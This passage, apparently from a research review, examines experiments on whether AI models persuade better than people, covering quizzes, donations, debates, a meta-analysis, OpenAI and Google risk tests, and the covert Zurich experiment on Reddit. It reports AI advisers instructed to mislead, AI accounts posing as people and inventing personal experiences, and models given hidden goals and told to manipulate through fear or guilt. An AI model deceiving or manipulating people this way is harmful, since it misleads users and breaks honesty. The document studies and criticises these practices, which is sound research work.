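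There is little direct evidence about speech. *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* summarises a working paper in which AI phone agents collected less from people with overdue loans than human callers did. This fits the prediction, but people may have other reasons to take a human debt collector more seriously. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which attentive listening over video did not make persuaders more effective. Those studies give some reason to doubt that a human face or voice would add much by itself, though they do not test whether an expert who can talk freely would catch up with an AI.

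### Donations, and what remained months later

An AI that is better than people at changing opinions may not be better at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on actions. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. An AI that outperforms human persuaders by supplying information might therefore do worse than they do at getting someone to act.

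In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, a kind of information that had worked well at getting people to act in the earlier research.

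According to the June version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

The paper's summary describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead of 10.8 pence, because the interval for the canvassers' own effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. With the same lead, the AI would have been less than twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect was 12 pence, and many times as effective if it was close to zero. The stakes were also low, since nobody could give more than £1 and the money was a bonus from the study.

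In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey, which they had not registered in advance. The survey took place about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the other two. The effects on opinion had faded substantially for both AI and human persuaders. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 to divide, and the effect on their giving was no longer detectable.

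As the effects of persuasion fade, the AI's lead shrinks too. For example, if the AI's effect and the human persuaders' effect both fell by 80%, a lead of 4.6 points would become 0.9. A campaign would get most of the larger lead if it reached people the day before a vote, but not if it reached them in the spring for an autumn election. Repeating the conversations might sustain the effects, or people might grow tired of the conversations.

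### Debates against other crowd workers

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their expert groups strong incentives and time to prepare. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set a much lower human baseline in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, and each debated either another participant or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random. Debaters had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants received about $3 whether or not they persuaded anyone.

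In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. For each kind of opponent, the next table gives the change in the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, relative to a human opponent without this information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
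|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without it | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal information | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The paper's best-known figure is that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This is the odds of 1.812 to 1 expressed as a probability (1.812/2.812). It excludes cases in which the two were equally persuasive, so it is not the share of debates that GPT-4 won.

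Only the version of GPT-4 with personal information clearly beat the human baseline, which suggested that tailoring its arguments made it more persuasive. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error in the direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07 instead of 0.04). Personal information may still have helped. The estimated gain in odds is 49%, but the interval runs from −3% to 128%.

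The human baseline in these debates was also unusual because participants tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been arguing. This happened in every condition except the one in which GPT-4 had personal information, so an AI that beats a human in this setting may do so partly by being less counterproductive. People can persuade themselves of a position by defending it, which may explain the shift, but the experiment had no neutral conversation, so it can't show how far participants would have moved without an opponent.

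The design favoured people in some ways. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more. Without personal information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than the human debaters. This is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that an AI loses much of its advantage when it has to be brief, although the two studies used different models, tasks and opponents.

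Participants correctly identified GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time and human opponents 52% of the time, which gives a d' of about 0.72 and a c of 0.31, a bias towards answering "AI". Those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have taken good arguments as a sign that their opponent was an AI. Adjusting for what participants believed reduced the 81% only to 70%, so their beliefs explain little of the result.

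### Paying the humans and sharing the arguments

Flat pay is a weakness of the debates, since people who gain nothing by persuading may not try very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human persuaders earned money when they steered someone taking a ten-question quiz towards a particular answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

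Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader wanted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person. Claude's lead was larger when the persuaders argued for wrong answers. These percentages include quiz takers who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so they are not directly comparable with shifts in opinion. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not, so a longer quiz might have produced a smaller lead.

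Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also gave GPT-4o and the human persuaders the same information, a list of ten arguments. Both tried to move people with firm views on immigration towards the middle of a seven-point scale. A third group simply read the list. The human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus.

Walter found no significant difference between any two of the three methods. With about 280 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the AI. But we would expect this result if an AI's lead comes mainly from having more information to offer. The plain list did at least as well as either kind of conversation and required no staff or computing.

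GPT-4o used a median of five arguments, compared with three for people, but participants changed their views less in the AI conversations that contained more arguments. The extra arguments may have annoyed them, or GPT-4o may have kept adding arguments when a participant would not change their mind.

### A chatbot against a 60-second video

A campaign considering a chatbot might compare it with an advertisement instead of a person in a chat window. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made this comparison for a proposal to let illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition rate. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing for the proposal. Others chatted with one of four AI models, which typically wrote 614 words over seven turns. A placebo group watched an unrelated video.

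On average, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. People who expressed any support counted as supporters, and those who were opposed or indifferent did not. The difference between the two effects is too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance (p < 0.001).

A conversation with these chatbots changed more minds than one viewing of this video, but the AI may not have argued better than the human advocate, because the two treatments also differed in medium, length and interactivity. At an ordinary speaking rate, a one-minute video contains about 150 words, a quarter of what the chatbots wrote. A chatbot, unlike a video, can also answer a particular person's objections.

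The chatbots' effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment was 50% larger than the video's, but interactivity alone could account for that gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the same AI models changed opinions 41% to 52% more in conversation than with a single written message. A human advocate who could talk to each viewer might have matched the chatbots, and an AI-written speech of the same length as the video might have done no better than the video. Chen and colleagues would need to test at least one of these to separate the effect of the argument's source from that of its format.

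The evidence on their other issue, opposition to a $15 minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the human effect from their own earlier experiment. That effect was 0.097, compared with 0.136 for the chatbots. Reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones lowered the human effect to 0.059 and almost doubled the AI's lead, from 0.039 to 0.077. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it can correct only for characteristics that both surveys measured. A baseline from an earlier experiment is a poor substitute for one measured at the same time, as with the voices and photographs whose scores changed between experiments.

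Chen and colleagues left out the human condition when they tested newer models in November 2025, reasoning that earlier models had already surpassed it. A campaign choosing between advertisements and chatbots also has to consider more than persuasive effect, because an advertisement needs a minute of someone's attention, while a chatbot needs a voter willing to exchange several messages.

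## What the persuaded person believes and reports

Most persuasion scores count any shift towards the persuader as a success, whether or not the persuader was right. When researchers know which claims are true, they can apply signal detection theory, as they do in studies of lie detection. Accepting correct advice is a hit, accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and a negative criterion (c) means the person tends to accept advice whether or not it is correct.

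Suppose people accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After an AI system has argued for each claim, they accept 75% of the true ones and 57% of the false ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 60% | 75% |
| False claims accepted | 40% | 57% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Correct judgments, if half the claims are true | 60% | 59% |

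The AI has made these people more willing to accept claims but no better informed. A researcher would report this change in criterion as teaching if the study tested only true claims, and as deception if it tested only false ones.

As in lie detection, the share of correct judgments depends on the mix of true and false claims. For these people, it rises from 60% to 72% if nine claims in ten are true and falls to 46% if nine in ten are false.

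### Opinions have no answer key

Most of the experiments with human persuaders measured agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy. Researchers can't divide a ten-point rise in support into hits and false alarms, because nobody can say which participants ought to have changed their minds. They could have the persuader argue for the policy with some people and against it with others. If opinion moved equally far in both directions, the side argued evidently made little difference. But that would not prove that the participants judged poorly, since both sides can have good arguments.

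In the revised version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-check of the persuaders' messages and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' answers barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

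This correlation does not measure d'. Mistakes by the fact-checker would weaken it, and one rating of a whole conversation can't show whether someone doubted a particular claim. But if participants had often noticed falsehoods, they should have rated the less accurate persuaders as clearly less honest.

### A quiz with right and wrong advice

The quiz run by Liu and colleagues had an answer key, and for each question the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Their answers would therefore have matched a correct recommendation 70.2% of the time and a wrong one 29.8% of the time.

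| Adviser | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' | c | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0.00 | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| A person | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 | 68.8% | 78.9% |

Both Claude and the human persuaders made quiz takers more willing to accept advice, but neither noticeably changed how well they told correct answers from wrong ones. The difference between Claude and the human persuaders in d', which measures that ability, is −0.03 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.20 to 0.14). Claude was more persuasive because it lowered quiz takers' criterion, the threshold for accepting an answer, further. Half of the advice was wrong, so quiz takers with an adviser gave no more correct answers than those without one, but they felt surer of their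 answers.

At these rates, Claude's advice would be better than no advice if it were correct more than 55% of the time, and better than human advice if both were correct more than 62% of the time.

A third of the question pool was about future events, such as whether a share price would rise, so persuaders could only go by recent trends. Without those questions, d' was 1.84 for human persuaders and 1.81 for Claude. In a later experiment with the language model DeepSeek v3, d' was 1.79 on the same types of question. The criterion varied much more, at −0.35 for humans, −0.65 for Claude and −0.50 for DeepSeek.

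Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. The decline came mainly from its wrong advice. Acceptance of that advice fell by about 1.6 points per question, while acceptance of its correct advice fell by a statistically insignificant 0.45 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned to discount Claude after noticing that it had misled them. When quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

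Over the course of the quiz, participants mostly became more reluctant to accept Claude's advice, good or bad, and only slightly better at telling the two apart. In the fitted trends, c, which measures that reluctance, rose from −0.69 on the first question to −0.41 on the last, while d', which measures the ability to tell good advice from bad, rose from about 1.25 to 1.40.

It is unclear what made Claude's advice so acceptable. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", than people did, and that compliance was higher for persuaders who used them more often. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than people did but were more persuasive.

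### Advisers with a track record

In the quiz, any one adviser was right about half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the adviser's reliability. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. During the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

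| Experiment and adviser | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, wrong in the final conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, wrong in the final conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

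A sensible listener should accept more advice from an adviser with a good record. Participants did this with the AI advisers, but only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. People often ask an AI about things they can't easily check, so the experiments without feedback may be closer to everyday use.

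The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with non-expert human advisers who were recruited online and had answered the questions themselves. In the final conversation, the adviser was correct about half the time regardless of its track record, so the results allow a signal detection analysis.

| Adviser | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |
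| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |

People were clearly much more willing to accept GPT-5's advice, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference in criterion of about 0.26 to 0.90. They may also have been worse at judging it, but the interval for the difference in d' runs from about −0.25 to 1.0, and Jones and colleagues' test was not significant (p = 0.27). These d' values should not be compared with those from the quiz, because quiz takers' knowledge helped them reject wrong advice, whereas Jones and colleagues chose questions so that participants' initial answers were right exactly half the time.

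Even if the difference in d' is real, the human advisers may have caused it. When they had to argue against their original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if their new position was true and 26% if it was false (d' = 1.29). When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43% (d' = 0.33). People may find it hard to argue for something they believe to be false. Human advisers also failed to argue for their assigned position in 9.1% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for the AI advisers across all four experiments. Reluctant liars are easier to detect, so a high d' does not necessarily mean that the listener is a good judge.

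Conversation with an AI can help people recognise good advice. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI and received no feedback accepted 81% of its correct advice and 48% of its wrong advice, for a d' of 0.93. Others, who saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer, accepted 25% of the correct hints and 32% of the wrong ones, for a d' of −0.21. Explanations seem to have given participants something to evaluate, although they also made participants more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice.

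This benefit depended on participants' confidence. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI advisers were about 17 percentage points more successful with correct advice than with wrong advice when participants were 90% confident in their own answer. At 50% confidence, the gap was only about one point. People probably ask for advice mostly when they are unsure, which is when these participants were least able to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

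### Unequal blinding

Persuasion experiments often don't tell participants whether the persuader is a person or an AI, for the same reason that patients in a drug trial should not know whether they received the drug or a placebo. But participants can guess from the messages. Both Liu and colleagues and Jones and colleagues asked participants afterwards which they thought their adviser had been.

| Experiment | People called human | AI called human | d' | c |
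|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, with Claude | 49% | 9% | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Fourth adviser experiment, with GPT-5 | 47% | 6% | 1.48 | 0.82 |

Nearly everyone who talked to an AI recognised it as one, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's, which may have revealed that it was an AI. The two groups therefore differed in what they believed about the source as well as in what they read.

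In the quiz, 91% of the people advised by Claude believed they were talking to an AI, compared with 51% of those advised by a person. For this 40-point gap to explain all of Claude's 7.6-point lead in compliance, believing that the adviser was an AI would have to raise compliance by 19 points (7.6 ÷ 0.4). But among quiz takers with a human adviser, those who thought the adviser was an AI did not comply significantly more or less than those who thought it was a person. The belief therefore probably accounts for little of the lead.

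Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask this question, because most participants had several conversations and it could have affected the later ones. They did ask participants to rate how human-like their partner seemed, and the AI scored 7.5 points higher when it had to write at human length and speed. This restriction, which also removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, therefore changed how human the AI seemed as well as how much it wrote.

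### Does believing that a text is AI-written reduce agreement?

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied whether people's agreement with a response is related to who they think wrote it. They collected decisions and short justifications from people and two GPT-3.5 models for 60 scenarios. Some scenarios involved no moral issue. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, or personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five. New participants guessed who had written each response, with a small bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it.

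Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. For unbiased judges, these figures would correspond to d' values of about 0.7 and 1.1. After GPT-3.5 shortened the older model's responses and added typing errors, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

Participants agreed more with the AI's responses than with people's on personal dilemmas, but less on scenarios without a moral issue. In all three kinds of scenario, they agreed less with responses they *believed* an AI had written.

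Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. The experiment can't establish that, because participants formed their own beliefs about the source, and they could have guessed that an AI wrote a response because they disagreed with it. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed lives against each other, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected such reasoning from an AI.

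To find out how readers' beliefs about who wrote a text affect their response, researchers have to assign those beliefs at random, for example by labeling the texts. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about policies carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how far participants changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

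Other experiments have found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which participants judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as written by a human, especially a human expert. In another, participants considered an AI source less competent but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A label can lower people's opinion of an author, or their rating of an argument, without making the argument less effective.

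### Answering to please the researcher

Participants sometimes guess what an experiment is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who rates a policy, hears ten minutes of argument for it and then sees the same scale again can easily guess the purpose. Subtracting the change in a group that had a neutral chat does not remove this effect, because a neutral chat gives no hint about which answer the researchers want.

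The AI's lead over human persuaders is less vulnerable to the demand effect, since both groups of participants hear arguments for the same position. The effect cancels out if it is equally strong in both groups, but it might not be if participants who recognise an AI suspect that the researchers are testing whether AI can persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come from a wish to please. In their follow-up survey, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's remaining effect is reasonable evidence that it changed some people's minds, but it doesn't show how much of the 11-point drop was real change that faded and how much was never sincere. The follow-up also provides no evidence that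 the human persuaders' original effect was sincere, because no detectable part of it remained.

Paying for accuracy is another safeguard, because following bad advice to please someone would have cost quiz takers money. Jones and colleagues did not pay for accuracy, and their helpful GPT-5 adviser shifted confidence by 82 points on average in the final conversation, far more than in most persuasion experiments. One reason is that the adviser always disagreed with participants at that stage, so their confidence had more room to change. The one-line hints help to rule out a simple demand effect. Participants who wanted to please could have followed a hint as easily as an argument, yet in the final round hints succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations.

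### Rated and actual persuasiveness

Asking people how persuasive a message is takes far fewer resources than measuring whether it changes their minds. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, supports using these ratings as a shortcut. It found a correlation of 0.41 between rated effectiveness and attitudes across 40 results, after correcting for imprecise measurement.

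*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) objects that such correlations cannot show whether ratings rank *messages* correctly. Even if the people who like a message are also the ones it persuades, the message with the higher average rating may not persuade more people. An invented example with two messages and two equal-sized groups of readers shows how this can happen.

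| Message and readers | Rated persuasiveness (1–7) | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A, sympathetic readers | 7 | 6 |
| A, sceptical readers | 5 | 2 |
| B, sympathetic readers | 6 | 8 |
| B, sceptical readers | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between ratings and opinion change in this table is 0.6, higher than in the meta-analysis. Message A has a higher average rating than message B, 6 against 5, but B changes opinion by 6 points on average and A by 4. A campaign that relied on the ratings would therefore choose the less persuasive message. If a person had written A and an AI had written B, researchers who collected only ratings would wrongly conclude that the person was more persuasive.

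Ratings collected after a conversation are also poor evidence of which technique worked, because people may rate a persuader highly simply because they were persuaded. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the persuader had encouraged them to give. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

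What people say about an adviser can also differ from what they do. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful AI's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its answer in the final conversation.

Participants in the adviser experiment were also unsure why the unhelpful AI was so often wrong. On seven-point scales, they gave almost equal ratings to the possibilities that it was mistaken (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had told it to argue for wrong answers. Someone who mistakes deliberate deception for error may keep consulting the same adviser on questions where they expect it to know more.

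## Pooled studies, field data and developers' tests

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled direct comparisons between language models and people as persuaders. They searched five databases up to May 2025 and kept seven studies, which had 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons in total.

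The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was close to zero, with a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). Hedges' g is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, and a positive value here means the AI was more persuasive. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders they recruited, by about four to eight points on a 100-point scale.

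### How both results can be right

The individual studies differed a great deal, which the confidence interval does not reflect because it measures only how precisely the average is known. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that sampling error explains only about a quarter of the variation among the 12 results. Their published figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a new study of the same general kind could easily find a g anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25.

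If ratings in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of 30 points, the leads of 4.1 to 8.2 points would be equivalent to a g of 0.14 to 0.27. Those leads don't contradict the pooled studies, but they are near the top of the range, and the reason for that needs explaining.

The pooled data give little support to the explanation that newer models are more persuasive. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the most recent model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant differences when they looked at the model alone. When they also adjusted for topic and for whether the persuasion took the form of a conversation, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were 0.22 ahead of the GPT-4 models, and Claude was 0.24 behind them.

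However, that adjusted analysis is unreliable. It accounts for 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimates six numbers from seven studies, each with its own combination of model, topic and format, so it would fit almost any set of results well. Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. Their coefficients for the quiz with paid persuaders add up to a g of −0.07, which would put Claude slightly behind people, although it was clearly ahead in the quiz itself.

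The evidence on conversation has the same weakness. Single messages did worse than conversations by 0.05 before adjustment, which could easily be chance, and by 0.49 after it. But every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comparison used a single message, and every Claude comparison used a conversation. Only the GPT-4 models appear in both formats, and their conversations were about politics while their single messages were about health. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides better evidence because it tested the same models in both formats and found them more persuasive in conversation. It does not show that conversation widens the AI's lead over people, who may also persuade better when they can respond to objections.

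Length fits the pattern best. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. In seven of the 12 pooled comparisons, the AI wrote one message of under 500 words. In two more, taken from Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at a time. So in nine of the 12 comparisons, the AI had little opportunity to overwhelm people with information. Hölbling and colleagues recorded length but did not test whether it mattered, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

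An ordinary writer with time to edit may be a stronger opponent for an AI than an expert typing live. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers, whose skill should have reduced the AI's lead. But the debaters had to compose every reply while the other person waited, whereas someone who writes a single message in advance can revise it. The pooled data cannot be used to test this explanation, because Hölbling and colleagues did not record who the human persuaders were, what they earned or how they prepared.

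### An average over different opponents

The meta-analysis of persuasion compares AI with very different groups of people, including debaters on flat pay, quiz players who could earn money by persuading, and the writers of propaganda and vaccination messages. The average difference it reports therefore depends partly on which groups the studies happened to use. Researchers can sensibly pool drug trials that use a placebo, because one sugar pill is much like another. The average would be similarly hard to interpret if each trial instead compared the drug with whatever the local doctors usually prescribed.

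Suppose an AI moves opinion by five points in each of two studies. Volunteers move it by two points in one study, and campaign staff move it by eight in the other. The AI outperforms the volunteers by three points and trails the campaign staff by three, so its average lead over humans is zero. Saying that it "matches human performance" would be wrong about both groups.

An average of Hackenburg and colleagues' results would have the same problem. The AI's mean lead over their five human groups is 5.7 points, but it would have been higher if they had recruited more laypeople and fewer experts.

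Expressing results in standard deviations makes them depend on how much participants' ratings vary. A five-point lead is a g of 0.25 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.17 if it is 30, so the same persuader can seem less effective because the audience was more divided. The studies also measured different things, from support for a policy to compliance in a quiz. Two of the 12 comparisons relied on ratings of how effective a message seemed, which are a weak substitute for measuring whether people changed their minds.

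A more useful meta-analysis would estimate separate average effects for AI systems, laypeople, paid amateurs and professionals, each measured against a neutral condition. Readers could then choose the comparison that matches their question. This would require more experiments to include a neutral condition, which Salvi and colleagues' debates did not.

### Secret comments on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to measure AI persuasion outside the laboratory. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a symbol called a delta to a commenter who changes their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

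PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human posts. A delta is a better outcome measure than a rating by a paid participant, because it comes from a person who held the opinion and had no reason to please a researcher. The human baseline is weak because the researchers compared the AI's comments with those people were already writing on the forum, and did not randomly assign posts to an AI or a human persuader.

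Some ordinary commenters are not trying to persuade anyone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 human comments are jokes, questions or expressions of agreement that earn no deltas, and 5% of the other 600 comments earn one. The success rate across all human comments is then 3%. An AI that always argues seriously and succeeds 9% of the time would look three times as persuasive as people, but would be only 1.8 times as persuasive as the people who were trying to persuade.

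People also choose which posts to answer, and when. They may pick subjects they know well, which would raise their success rate, or arrive after someone else has already changed the poster's mind, which would lower it. The AI answered randomly selected posts, according to VIVE's *The Secret AI Experiment That Fooled Reddit Users* (2025), a company blog post. Random selection makes the AI's results more representative of the forum, but not comparable with those of people who chose which posts to answer.

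The AI accounts posed as people, so they could invent relevant personal experience, whereas honest commenters could only draw on their own. A fair comparison would forbid such inventions if it were testing argument, or let human writers invent things too if it were testing deception. The AI also had a disadvantage. *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the comments of 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, and hidden comments could not win deltas.

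The AI's success rate depends on whether it is measured per comment or per post. Its 137 deltas amount to 7.7% of its comments, or 12.9% of the 1,061 posts mentioned on VIVE's blog if each delta came from a different post. Comparing the AI's rate per post with people's rate per comment would then overstate the AI's relative success by a factor of about 1.7.

A randomised version would assign each new post to either an AI or a recruited human writer. Both would reply after the same delay, from similar accounts, under the same honesty rules. The forum's users would also have to agree to take part, which the Zurich researchers did not ask of them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the lead researcher received a warning. The researchers decided not to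 publish after Reddit and the forum's moderators objected, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The claim of a three- to sixfold advantage therefore never went through peer review, and it deserves much less weight than the randomised experiments.

### OpenAI's comparison with Reddit users

The moderators contrasted the Zurich experiment with research by OpenAI, which used material from the same forum without experimenting on its members. OpenAI's models wrote replies to existing posts, and human testers compared their persuasiveness with that of replies by Reddit users. The score is the probability that testers rate a model's reply as more persuasive than a randomly selected human one. OpenAI describes this as roughly the model's percentile among humans.

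Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* reports the scores over time. ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, scored at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and the full o1 model in the high 80s. The 82% in the headline is the score for o3-mini, released in early 2025. OpenAI said it would regard scores above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.

Each score comes from forced choices between an AI and a human reply, so the formula for d' applies. A score of 82% corresponds to a difference of 1.29 standard deviations. If AI and human replies vary equally, the average o3-mini reply was more persuasive than about 90% of human replies. OpenAI's threshold of 95% was demanding by this measure, because it corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations. On the same assumption, the average AI reply would have to be more persuasive than about 99% of human replies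 to reach it.

The human baseline was weak, however. A randomly selected Reddit reply may be hasty, and its writer was not paid to persuade. Replies that had won a delta, which the forum already labels, would have been a better baseline for a claim about superhuman persuasion. The test also has the opposite weakness to the Zurich experiment. It controls the comparison but measures ratings by testers who may never have held the opinion in question. A model could win 95% of the comparisons and still change very few minds if most human replies change none.

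OpenAI used the results to help assign each model a risk rating for persuasion. Under the Preparedness Framework in force when it released o1, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if the rating was "high" or lower (OpenAI, 2024). In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, so a persuasion score could no longer block a release under it. OpenAI instead relied on its usage policies and investigations of misuse to address the problem.

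### Google's comparison with flip cards

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still defines a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a critical level. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with additional severe harm as a reasonable consequence. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the level exploratory, and the definition does not specify how large a change is "substantial". The framework was published in April and was still the newest edition in September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

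Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the experiments behind Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the subject in one of three ways:

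- talking to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt;
- talking to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive;
- turning over cards with written information that favoured one side.

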